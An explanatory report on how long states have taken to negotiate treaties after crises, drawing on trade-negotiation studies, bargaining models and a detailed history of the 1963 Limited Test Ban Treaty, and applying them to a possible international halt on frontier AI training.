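# How quickly states have negotiated treaties after a crisis, and what that implies for an AI halt

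## How the time taken by a treaty is measured

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. States have often negotiated treaties after a disaster or an alarming scientific finding, taking from a few months to many years. The main cases are the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the two nuclear-accident conventions that followed Chernobyl in 1986, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer and the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025. These cases are relevant to how long governments would need to agree on a treaty if they decided during a crisis to stop training frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and no text existed.

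In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, which they believe the world lacks. On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Ten days later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Even a slowdown, which would fall short of a halt, faces obstacles. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition between companies and between countries, the profit motive, and resistance from President Trump.

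A crisis might clear some of those obstacles. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Drawing on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19, it also concludes that attempts to build institutions and monitoring from scratch after a crisis will probably fail. If both claims hold, governments would become willing to agree when they had the least time to draft an agreement.

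### What an AI halt is, and why delay matters

An AI halt is an agreed stop to training AI systems above a stated level of compute or capability. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a system. They measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a halt, proposes such limits. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. People could still use existing models. The upper limit is low by the standards of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model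 already public by then, took about four times as much compute.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, uses "Halt" more broadly, to mean a global moratorium, possibly lasting decades, on both developing and deploying frontier systems. It reserves "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments impose a Halt on demand. A stop on training alone covers less, so any estimate of the time needed to negotiate one is probably too low for the broader Halt.

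Delay matters because training continues during negotiations unless somebody stops it. The systems improve, and a limit written in FLOP becomes weaker, because better algorithms and data make a model trained with a fixed amount of compute more capable each year. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency doubles in twelve months. A run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the year then achieves what took 2 × 10^24 at the start, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP is half as strict as it was a year earlier. Negotiators could lower the limit, but they would then have more chips to find and monitor.

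One country could stop first and negotiate during the pause. Barnett and Scher discuss this for the United States, and suggest that making a sacrifice at home might also persuade other governments that it was serious. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere might hold for a couple of years. Both figures are rough and now a year old. On these estimates, a unilateral pause would be long enough for a negotiation of four months but not for one of fourteen.

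### The stages of treaty-making

Most treaties pass through all of these stages, though states sometimes merge them or take them in a different order. For example, a draft may exist long before anyone has a mandate to negotiate it.

| Stage | Who acts | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | Nobody need act: an accident, an attack or a scientific finding | A risk that governments treat as urgent |
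| Mandate | Governments, often through an international body | A formal decision to negotiate, stating what the talks are to produce |
| First draft | A government, a secretariat or a group of experts | A text that others can amend |
| Negotiation | National delegations | Revised drafts with fewer disputed passages |
| Adoption | The negotiating states together | The final wording |
| Signature | Leaders, foreign ministers or authorised envoys | A declared intention to join |
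| Ratification | Each state separately, usually after domestic approval | That state's formal consent to be bound |
| Entry into force | Nobody new: it follows when the treaty's own conditions are satisfied | Duties that bind the states that have accepted them |
| Working verification | Inspectors, a treaty body or national agencies | A means for parties to check on one another |

The shock that prompts a treaty can be hard to date, and choosing a later date makes the negotiations look faster. A reactor explosion can be dated to the hour, but a slow build-up of alarm has no clear start. A history of AI policy in 2026 could count from the July staff statement, the labs' announcements in September, or some event still to come.

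Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines it as the formal act by which the parties establish a treaty's form and content, whether they vote on the text, initial it or sign it. Adoption does not bind the parties, and signature usually doesn't either. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that most multilateral treaties provide for signature subject to ratification. A state that signs on those terms takes on no positive duties, but it must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That obligation would have some value in a halt, since a government that signed and then launched an enormous training run would find it hard to reconcile the two. Some treaties, mostly between two countries, do bind on signature alone, so two governments in a hurry could skip ratification if their own constitutions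 allowed it.

Ratification can take years. It involves two acts that are easy to confuse: a state approves the treaty at home, under its constitutional procedure, and then deposits a signed instrument with the treaty's official custodian. Only the deposit counts internationally, and the United Nations notes that there is generally no deadline for it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, dates from 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980, ten years and eight months later, according to LegaCarta's reference page of the same name. A related convention of 1986, on treaties involving international organisations, was still not in force in 2021.

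Verification comes last in the table because a treaty can bind states before inspections are in place. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Barnett and Scher expect a similar lag for AI. They treat a short pause as a separate phase because the infrastructure for a long halt would not be ready at once.

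### Four ways of timing the same treaty

People usually measure how long a treaty took by one of three intervals. The first runs from the shock, meaning the event that alarmed governments, to the adoption of an agreed text. The second runs from the start of formal talks, when delegations first meet under a mandate, to adoption. The third runs from the shock to entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding, and so includes ratification. A fourth measure counts the years before the shock in which governments or their experts had already been drafting relevant rules.

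An invented case shows how much these measures can differ. Experts from a dozen governments begin drafting rules on the shipping of a toxic solvent in March 2004. Work is slow because no minister cares about it. In March 2010 a tanker carrying the solvent explodes in a harbour. Governments agree on a mandate that December, delegations meet from February 2011, and in May 2011 they adopt a convention that keeps most of the experts' draft. It enters into force in September 2013. Port inspectors start work in March 2015.

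| Measure | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal talks to agreed text | February 2011 | May 2011 | 3 months |
| Shock to agreed text | March 2010 | May 2011 | 14 months |
| Shock to binding force | March 2010 | September 2013 | 3 years 6 months |
| Drafting before the shock | March 2004 | March 2010 | 6 years |

The time a treaty takes depends on which start and end dates are used. States concluded the convention in three months, but ships sailed under no binding rule for three and a half years after the explosion, and no one inspected them until five years after it. The 1963 test ban took days or years to negotiate, depending on the start date.

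The three-month figure is most misleading when applied to a new problem. Anyone who cites the solvent convention as proof that states can agree a halt to AI training in three months is assuming six years of earlier drafting, and perhaps nobody has done that drafting for AI. Adding back the full six years would be equally wrong, because the experts met rarely and had no political backing, whereas a frightened government can assign fifty lawyers to the work full time. An unprepared negotiation on the same subject would probably have taken more than fourteen months from the explosion, and quite possibly much less than the seven years and two months between the first draft and the adopted text.

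The length of formal talks can also overstate the time states spent bargaining. The 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of negotiation, but the talks were intermittent.

The relevant interval depends on the question. The speed of diplomacy is measured by the time from the shock to an agreed text, considered alongside the years of earlier drafting. If the concern is what developers do in the meantime, the relevant interval is the time from the shock until the treaty becomes binding, and the date when verification began to work also matters.

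### Provisional application

States can shorten the wait between adoption and legal effect through provisional application, which means applying a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention permits this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way, such as through an exchange of letters. The UN International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) lists urgency among the reasons for using it.

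Provisional application can begin within days. Three treaties between the European Union and the United Kingdom, all dated 30 December 2020, applied provisionally from 1 January 2021 until the end of April. The practice is not unusual. Of 59 treaties that the West African regional bloc ECOWAS concluded between 1975 and 2010, all but 11 provided for it. States may also provisionally apply only the parts of a treaty they need immediately. The International Law Commission mentions clauses that set up monitoring bodies, which can then start work before the whole treaty is in force. If the solvent convention had applied provisionally from the day it was adopted, its rules would have taken effect fourteen months after the explosion instead of forty-two.

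Provisional application has two weaknesses that would matter in a halt. First, the International Law Commission insists that it does not let states bypass domestic procedures, so a government that needs its legislature's consent may be unable to apply a treaty provisionally. The United Nations General Assembly, in the resolution that welcomed the Commission's guide, also stressed that provisional application is voluntary and optional. Second, a state can leave easily. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, one of them can end its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, whereas a state that has ratified must follow the treaty's rules on withdrawal. Each side in a halt would fear that the other was about to resume training, so negotiators would want to write a notice period into the treaty.

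### Prepared texts, guidelines and outside proposals

How much the years of drafting before a shock count depends on what they produced. A prepared text is a draft with treaty-ready clauses that governments had already proposed, or worked through together, before the shock or before the final talks. The clauses themselves are useful, and by arguing over them each delegation has learned which passages the others will refuse.

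Non-binding guidelines are further still from a finished treaty. They may settle much of the substance, sometimes with governments' approval, but they create no obligations between states. The commission's guide to provisional application, for example, is not legally binding, although its annex contains sample clauses from real treaties that a drafter could copy. Turning guidelines into a treaty means changing advice into obligations and adding final clauses, which cover matters such as who may join and when the treaty takes effect. The United Nations requires its own departments to send draft final clauses to its treaty lawyers before a text is finalized, because unclear clauses cause problems for the parties later.

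An outside group's proposal can look more like a treaty than guidelines do and still be further from adoption. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban the creation of superintelligent AI, has numbered articles, voting rules and a 15-seat executive council. It also states that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, that many of its thresholds are guesses, and that its annexes are incomplete. Better drafting would fix the annexes but would not show what Beijing or Washington would accept. The draft becomes a prepared text only when a government formally proposes it or several governments work through it together. If university lawyers had written the solvent rules between 2004 and 2010, the delegates of 2011 could still have borrowed their wording, but they would not have heard one another's objections until February.

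## How long negotiations usually take, and what lengthens them

In the invented solvent case, states adopted a text fourteen months after the explosion. Whether that is quick depends on how long treaties normally take to negotiate, and for many years nobody had collected those figures. In *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) noted that scholars knew very little about what happens during such negotiations. They introduced a dataset of 170 agreements on several subjects, recording how long the talks for each one lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part.

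The clearest averages come from trade, where there are many cases and governments tend to announce talks publicly. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021) reports more than a thousand preferential trade agreements by 2020. In these agreements, a limited group of countries give one another better terms than they give outsiders.

### The length of trade talks

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, measured how long governments took to negotiate 88 trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the dates when governments announced that talks would begin and when they announced a deal. The average gap was 28 months.

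This measure runs from the announcement of talks, slightly before the first formal meeting, to the agreed text. By this measure, the solvent negotiation lasted five months, from the mandate in December 2010 to adoption in May 2011. Signature often came weeks or months after the parties announced a deal, partly because lawyers still had to turn the political bargain into a contract.

The time taken varies widely around the average. Konken traced American and Canadian attempts at trade agreements between 1980 and 2020. The United States reached a shallow deal with China in three months, while Canada and South Korea took 103 months.

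To find out what separates quick talks from slow ones, Moser and Rose modelled the rate at which talks conclude. This is roughly the chance that a negotiation still open today will produce a deal tomorrow:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate of conclusion after t days of talks. The baseline, h₀(t), is common to all the negotiations and may rise or fall over time. Each x is a feature of a particular negotiation, such as the number of countries in it, and its coefficient, β, measures how strongly that feature affects the rate. A negative coefficient means a lower rate of conclusion, and so longer talks.

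The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the number of partners is −0.642, so doubling the number of partners multiplies the rate at which talks conclude by 2^(−0.642), or about 0.64. Given sampling error, this multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.76. On any given day, talks among four countries are 64% as likely to conclude as talks between two that have run for the same time and are otherwise alike. With twenty countries instead of two, the figure is 23%.

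Geography matters about as much. Having partners from more than one region of the world cuts the rate in half (the coefficient is −0.687), so going from two neighbours to four countries on different continents would cut it to about a third.

These are changes in a rate, and converting them to months requires a further assumption. If the baseline rate were constant, halving the rate would double the expected length of the talks, and doubling the number of partners would lengthen an average of 28 months to about 44. The model allows the baseline to vary, so 44 months is only a rough guide.

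Talks between richer countries and between countries more open to trade also finished sooner. Population, the income gap between partners and the presence of the United States made no measurable difference. In one version of their model, Moser and Rose replaced the number of partners with a marker for two-party talks and found that these concluded at about 2.8 times the rate of the rest.

They found no clear effect from covering services as well as goods, but that is a crude measure of how much a deal demands. Mölders (2015), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, found that deeper provisions went with longer negotiations and ratification, and that political constraints on leaders also lengthened negotiations. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, found something similar in 198 trade negotiations. Democracies generally finished faster than autocracies, but their leaders became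 reluctant once a deal required new commitments on about 19% or more of the provisions in their usual template. Investment, services, intellectual property and product standards caused the most difficulty. All of these affect domestic law, so a government has more people to persuade at home.

### World trade rounds

The negotiations that come closest to including every state are the global trade rounds, held first under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and then under its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Moser and Rose list the rounds and their dates.

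| Round | Began | Concluded | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | April 1947 | October 1947 | 23 | 6 months |
| Annecy | April 1949 | August 1949 | 13 | 4 months |
| Torquay | September 1950 | April 1951 | 38 | 7 months |
| Geneva II | January 1955 | May 1956 | 26 | 16 months |
| Dillon | September 1960 | July 1962 | 26 | 22 months |
| Kennedy | May 1964 | June 1967 | 62 | 37 months |
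| Tokyo | September 1973 | November 1979 | 102 | 74 months |
| Uruguay | September 1986 | April 1994 | 123 | 91 months |
| Doha | November 2001 | Unfinished in 2012 | 153 | Over 123 months |

At the 1947 trade talks in Geneva, 23 countries reduced 45,000 tariffs in half a year. The Uruguay Round, with 123 participants, took more than seven and a half years. Moser and Rose take the history of trade rounds as evidence that negotiations last longer when more countries take part, but they warn that a handful of rounds is little to generalise from.

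The number of participants can explain only part of how long a trade round takes. The Torquay round had 38 participants and finished in seven months, whereas the Dillon round had 26 and took 22. If the coefficient from the regional agreements applied here, going from 23 participants to 123 would cut the rate of conclusion to about a third, which with a constant baseline would lengthen a round from six months to eighteen. The round with 123 participants took 91 months. Something else lengthened the later rounds, most likely their subject matter. Konken points out that the industries left to liberalise today are largely ones that governments have long protected. A new round may therefore have to deal with disputes that earlier rounds avoided.

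### Why trade is a weak guide to security

The 28 months may be too low an estimate for an arms treaty or a halt to AI training. Trade officials rarely start from scratch, because states reuse provisions from earlier trade agreements, and the United States and the European Union have model agreements that others adapt. An ordinary trade negotiation is therefore like talks that begin with a prepared text, and a security negotiation on a new subject could easily take longer. Security treaties also tend to need more checking, since an undetected violation may be dangerous, not just expensive.

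Urgency points the opposite way. Trade talks seldom have much of it, because the existing level of trade continues while the delegations argue.

There is some direct evidence that the same feature can have opposite effects in the two fields. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied the negotiation of 168 multilateral agreements, testing whether the time taken depended on the number of parties, the duration of the agreement and the involvement of international and nongovernmental organisations. When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, security negotiations took longer and other negotiations took less time.

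One possible reason is that states hand a security problem to an international body after they have failed to settle it among themselves. If so, the problem was already difficult before the body became involved. On postal rates or fisheries, an organisation's draft may save states from having to write their own. Whatever the explanation, an organisation's early draft may not save time on every subject.

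### Why a lasting deal takes longer to agree

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states find it harder to agree on one of several possible deals when they expect to deal with each other for decades. Once they have a deal, the same expectation makes cooperation easier, because each can punish the other's cheating later.

Fearon's model has two states and two possible agreements. Both states prefer either agreement to none, but they disagree about which is better. In this situation, which game theorists call a war of attrition, each state can hold out in the hope that the other will give way, but both are worse off until they agree.

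Suppose the deal that the first state prefers is worth x to it each year, and the other deal is worth y. The extra benefit of winning is x − y, and it arrives every year for as long as the agreement lasts. A government that discounts the future at a yearly rate r values that whole stream at (x − y)/r. If r is small, meaning that later benefits count for nearly as much as present ones, the prize is large. Waiting is also cheap, since a deal next year is almost as good as a deal today. Both sides therefore hold out longer. If c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement, the expected delay is:

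(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, each cost is 5 and r is 10%. Winning is then worth about 20% more than conceding. The expected delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of settling within a year. Halving the discount rate to 5% doubles the expected delay to two years and lowers the chance of settling within a year to 39%.

Higher costs, by contrast, shorten the delay. Returning r to 10% and doubling each cost to 10 cuts the expected delay to six months. A shock plausibly speeds up a negotiation in this way, by making another month without an agreement more painful. It helps less if it also makes it matter more who gets the better terms.

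All these figures describe the slowest kind of outcome that the model allows. In others, one side may concede at once.

Fearon finds the same reasoning in a 1955 memorandum by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up that advantage for little in return. The arms race was expensive for both countries, but Dulles expected the Soviet Union to have trouble sustaining it first.

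Trade negotiators have behaved similarly. In the Kennedy Round, self-imposed deadlines achieved little. The main concessions came in 1967, just before the negotiating authority that Congress had granted the American government expired. In the Uruguay Round, the parties let even that sort of deadline pass three times. A deadline shortens talks when the parties believe they will lose the deal if they miss it.

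Fearon acknowledges that the model has a serious limitation, because real states can usually split the difference instead of choosing between two fixed packages. If they can do so freely and know each other's priorities, standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement. Delay returns when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is then a way to show that one can wait. Even so, theory does not settle whether a longer future must lengthen the talks. Fearon adds that technical complexity, scientific disputes and building coalitions at home also cause delays.

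*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) tested whether agreements expected to be short-lived are quicker to negotiate, using a random sample of international agreements from different fields. Negotiations took twice as long when an agreement had no fixed end date and states had no other reason to expect it to be short-lived. On this evidence, a moratorium with an expiry date should be quicker to agree than a permanent ban.

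It is hard to tell how much end dates speed up negotiations, because states do not attach them at random. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use end dates more when they are less certain how an agreement will turn out. Agreements with end dates may therefore differ in other ways that affect the length of talks, and adding an end date to a difficult treaty might not halve the time. Bearce and colleagues also note that the quicker agreement may be less durable. If the parties want to continue after the end date, they will have to bargain again, perhaps when they are less afraid.

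### Why unanimity can cause delay

Adding countries to a negotiation lengthens it more when each has a veto. At the WTO, for example, a single member's refusal made the organisation miss a December 2002 deadline in talks linked to its patent rules. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models why such delays happen even when everyone would gain from agreeing at once.

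At the start of each session in their model, any party may declare that it will reject a deal giving it less than a certain share. A minister might do this by promising it publicly at home. The declaration is sometimes binding, but sometimes the party finds an excuse to drop it. A randomly chosen party then proposes how to divide the benefits, and the others accept or refuse.

If a deal needs everyone's consent, a party gains by declaring a tough position, because the proposer must satisfy that party. Every party has the same incentive. If too many of these declarations are binding at once, the demands add up to more than there is to share, and the session fails.

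Talks with more parties are more likely to stall. Suppose, for illustration, that each party has a one-in-ten chance of arriving at a session with a binding demand that the others can't meet. Two parties would get through the session 81% of the time, and twenty would do so 12% of the time. Long gaps between sessions make the delays worse, since each failed session then sets the talks back by months instead of days.

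In the model, the delay disappears under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all parties but one to agree. The others can leave out a party that asks for too much, so each party moderates its demands to be included. This result depends on the group being able to do without any particular member. Outvoting the Soviet Union would not have produced a useful limit on Soviet missiles. A conference may adopt a text by majority, but the states in the minority remain free not to ratify it. Majority voting therefore saves the most time where no single state is indispensable. Where two or three states matter far more than the rest, it may be faster to begin with them and invite the others later.

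### Talks that ended without a treaty

Moser and Rose included only agreements that states had signed and reported to the WTO. This is the usual method, and it is convenient because a finished treaty has a text and a date. But the resulting average measures only how long successful talks took, and a government opening negotiations doesn't yet know whether its own talks will succeed.

Konken's data show how much the method can leave out. Fifty percent of the trade negotiations that Canada began between 1980 and 2020 failed. For the United States the figure was 42%, or 44% without the two negotiations still under way. Konken counted a negotiation once the governments had publicly announced talks and held at least one formal round. It was classed as a failure if the parties had not met for at least 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the next 12.

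This rule could misclassify a long pause as a collapse. Canada's talks with the European Free Trade Association, a group of four countries outside the European Union, stopped for six years after 2000 and still produced an agreement in 2007. But Konken found no other talks that resumed after so long a gap, and almost none of the successful negotiations had a break longer than 18 months.

Failed negotiations lasted 36.6 months on average, compared with 21.8 months for those that had succeeded or were still going on. Canada spent 113 months and twelve rounds on a joint agreement with four Central American countries before giving up and pursuing one with Honduras alone. The averages imply that failed talks took up about 58% of the months the two governments spent negotiating.

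Negotiations that had succeeded or were continuing averaged about 22 months. Including the failures, which run longer, raises the average to 28.6 months, and many of those attempts produced no agreement. Completed treaties therefore make diplomacy look faster and more reliable than it is. Any average of completed negotiations also omits those that have gone on the longest without a result, such as the Doha Round, which had already run for more than ten years when Moser and Rose wrote.

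Konken's failure rates should not be applied to crises unchanged. The United States and Canada could walk away from talks because trade was already fairly open, and they did so more readily the more agreements they had. Konken estimates that the chance of failure rises from 34% for a country with one earlier success to 74% for a country with fifteen. A government that expects disaster without a treaty has more reason to keep negotiating. But the failed talks involved about ten parties on average and the others about three, so a negotiation among many states would start at a disadvantage.

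Even a complete record of failed talks would miss the cases in which states never tried to negotiate. Fearon argues that states don't bargain seriously over an agreement they believe they could never enforce. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, the American government maintained that arms control without them was unsafe, and the bargaining was largely for show. In the early 1960s satellites began to allow each side to count the other's missiles from above, which made possible the strategic arms talks that led to the agreements of 1972. The hardest arguments in those talks were about which weapons to limit and at what levels. Timing only those talks would leave out the years in which the lack of a way to verify an agreement kept serious talks from starting. Crises after which governments never opened negotiations are also left out, because there is no duration to record.

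## Finishing an existing draft: the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on its text in Moscow in July 1963. This was nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

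The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and the Americans and British had proposed most of the treaty's text in August 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis began. The ten-day Moscow talks are therefore a less clear example of governments acting fast after a crisis than they first appear.

### From ten days to eight years

| From | To | Length |
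|---|---|---|
| Moscow talks open, 15 July 1963 | Agreed text, 25 July 1963 | 10 days |
| Moscow talks open | Signature, 5 August 1963 | 21 days |
| Missile crisis ends, 28 October 1962 | Agreed text | 270 days |
| Missile crisis ends | Signature | 281 days |
| Missile crisis ends | Entry into force, 10 October 1963 | 347 days |
| US-British draft, 27 August 1962 | Agreed text | 332 days |
| Three-power talks open, 31 October 1958 | Agreed text | Almost 4 years 9 months |
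| First Soviet proposal, May 1955 | Agreed text | 8 years 2 months |

Sources disagree about the shortest of these intervals. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* and the State Department narrative in the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* give ten days, while the JFK Library gives twelve. None explains its count, but the dates in the communiqué in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963) would produce both figures. The Western delegations reached Moscow on 14 July, met the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, on the 15th and initialled the text on the 25th. The initialling came ten days after the first meeting, or on the twelfth day if the day of arrival counts as the first.

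Moser and Rose timed trade agreements from the announcement of talks. Measured that way, the test ban treaty took 45 days if the count starts with President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, which announced the Moscow meeting, or 59 months if it starts in August 1958, when President Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to negotiate a test ban.

Ratification was quick as well. The Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, seven weeks after signature. The treaty needed ratification only from its three original parties, which all deposited their instruments in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 October (UK government, *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1964).

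### The dispute over inspections

Fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion, first made nuclear testing an international issue. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo released 15 megatons, almost twice what the testers expected, and its fallout contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban the following year, but as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed every foreign military base. The United States could not accept that because it had troops in Europe.

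In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with a historical introduction, summarises their findings. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts, or how the organisation running them would decide that a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. Formal talks and a moratorium on testing began that October, and the talks soon stalled on both questions.

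Only underground tests required inspections. An explosion in the air leaves debris that other countries can collect from outside the tester's territory. An underground explosion shakes the ground like a small earthquake, and the two often looked the same on the seismographs of the time. The United States therefore wanted the right to send a team to the site of an unexplained tremor. The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over each visit. Khrushchev called inspection a cover for spying, and later admitted in a memoir that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was in a relatively weak position. Eisenhower did see inspection as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country.

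A technical mistake prolonged the argument. In January 1959 the American government announced that new data showed many more earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions. Air Force analysts had overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates rightly challenged the figures, but the analysis was so highly classified that no one found the error for several years.

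By the spring of 1960 the two sides were close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests. Their leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on the small tests. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of settling both issues at that month's Paris summit disappeared.

Under Kennedy, the dispute narrowed to a few visits a year. The usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20, meant to sample 20 percent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. The United States later considered eight to ten visits enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union had offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. If there were a hundred tremors a year,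 three visits would have covered 3 percent of them, although inspectors would have picked the most suspicious ones.

A compromise of four inspections would not have ended the dispute, because the governments had not agreed on what an inspection would involve. In an interview published by ADST, a diplomatic oral-history organisation in the United States, James Goodby, an American official in the talks, recalled that his side offered to discuss numbers once the Soviets described what inspectors could do. The Soviets refused to discuss procedure and kept to their figure of three. Goodby thought the Senate was unlikely to ratify a treaty on those terms.

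### The draft of August 1962

Early in 1962 Goodby concluded that a comprehensive ban was probably unachievable, and proposed offering the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties. One would ban all tests and require inspections. The other would exempt underground tests, so it would not need inspectors. The Soviet Union had refused two earlier offers of an atmospheric ban, made by Eisenhower in April 1959 and by Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in September 1961. Unlike those offers, Goodby's proposal included a finished text.

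Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, did most of the drafting that summer. They went through five versions with the British before showing the text to the Defense Department. Goodby remembers having a free hand because nobody else in the State Department was much interested. In a later essay, he used the treaty to argue for small agencies with direct access to the president, like the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he had worked.

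The two governments presented both drafts in Geneva on 27 August 1962. The limited one is four pages long in the United Nations' *Draft treaty* (1962). The American delegate, Arthur Dean, explained both drafts the next day, and the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) shows how much more the comprehensive one had to contain. It would have set up a 15-member international commission, with an executive officer and staff, and three classes of detection station. Existing stations were to join the system within six months, and new ones were to begin work after twelve. The draft also had rules for certifying a tremor as suspicious, choosing the area to search and getting a team there. Dean was willing to let Soviet pilots fly the inspectors in, on routes the Soviet government chose. The limited treaty needed none of these provisions,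 and Dean predicted that it would not take long to negotiate.

The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected it at the same meeting. He argued that banning three kinds of test would make the fourth legal and so speed up the arms race. The Soviet Union preferred its own proposal of November 1961, under which each country would monitor a complete ban from its own territory.

When the missile crisis broke out in October, two of the three governments had already agreed on a draft treaty, and the third had rejected it.

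### The Moscow talks

Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat whom Khrushchev knew and liked, and Britain sent Lord Hailsham, its science minister. Their first meeting with Khrushchev lasted three hours and twenty minutes and settled the dispute over inspections, which had blocked agreement since 1958. Khrushchev would accept none, not even the two or three offered earlier, which ruled out a comprehensive ban. Harriman recorded his government's preference for one and moved on. Kimball and Boese report a hint that the Soviets had never planned to discuss underground tests. When American delegates telephoned the Soviet geophysicists they knew, nobody answered.

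Khrushchev then handed over a short test ban treaty and a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Treaty countries. Harriman handed over the draft of August 1962, saying that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, might have forgotten it. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev suggested taking the best parts of both drafts for the final text.

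Gromyko led the Soviet side from the next day. At Harriman's suggestion, the delegations went through the two test ban drafts article by article, leaving the preamble for later. Gromyko accepted four Western provisions at that session. These provisions banned underground tests that spread debris abroad, forbade helping anyone else to test, gave each of the three original parties a veto over amendments, and brought the treaty into force after ratification. Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko stressed that the Soviets would take some clauses as they stood or "almost unchanged", and hoped for something in return. The Soviets wanted the provisions on peaceful explosions and withdrawal removed.

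The ministers gave the wording to a drafting committee, which met at eleven the next morning, the third day of the talks. By three that afternoon it had agreed on Article I, the ban itself, except for a cross-reference to the disputed clause on peaceful explosions. In *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman and Fisher described the state of every article and expected agreement on the test ban once the two sides had agreed on withdrawal from the treaty.

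American engineers hoped to use nuclear charges for excavation, and the 1962 draft allowed this if all three original parties consented. Gromyko thought any exception would weaken the treaty in the public's eyes. The footnotes to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* show that Washington had already authorised him to trade the clause for a withdrawal clause, intending to restore it later by amendment. Harriman offered that trade on 17 July. On 22 July Gromyko agreed only that a party could propose an amendment, and the treaty bans peaceful explosions along with weapons tests.

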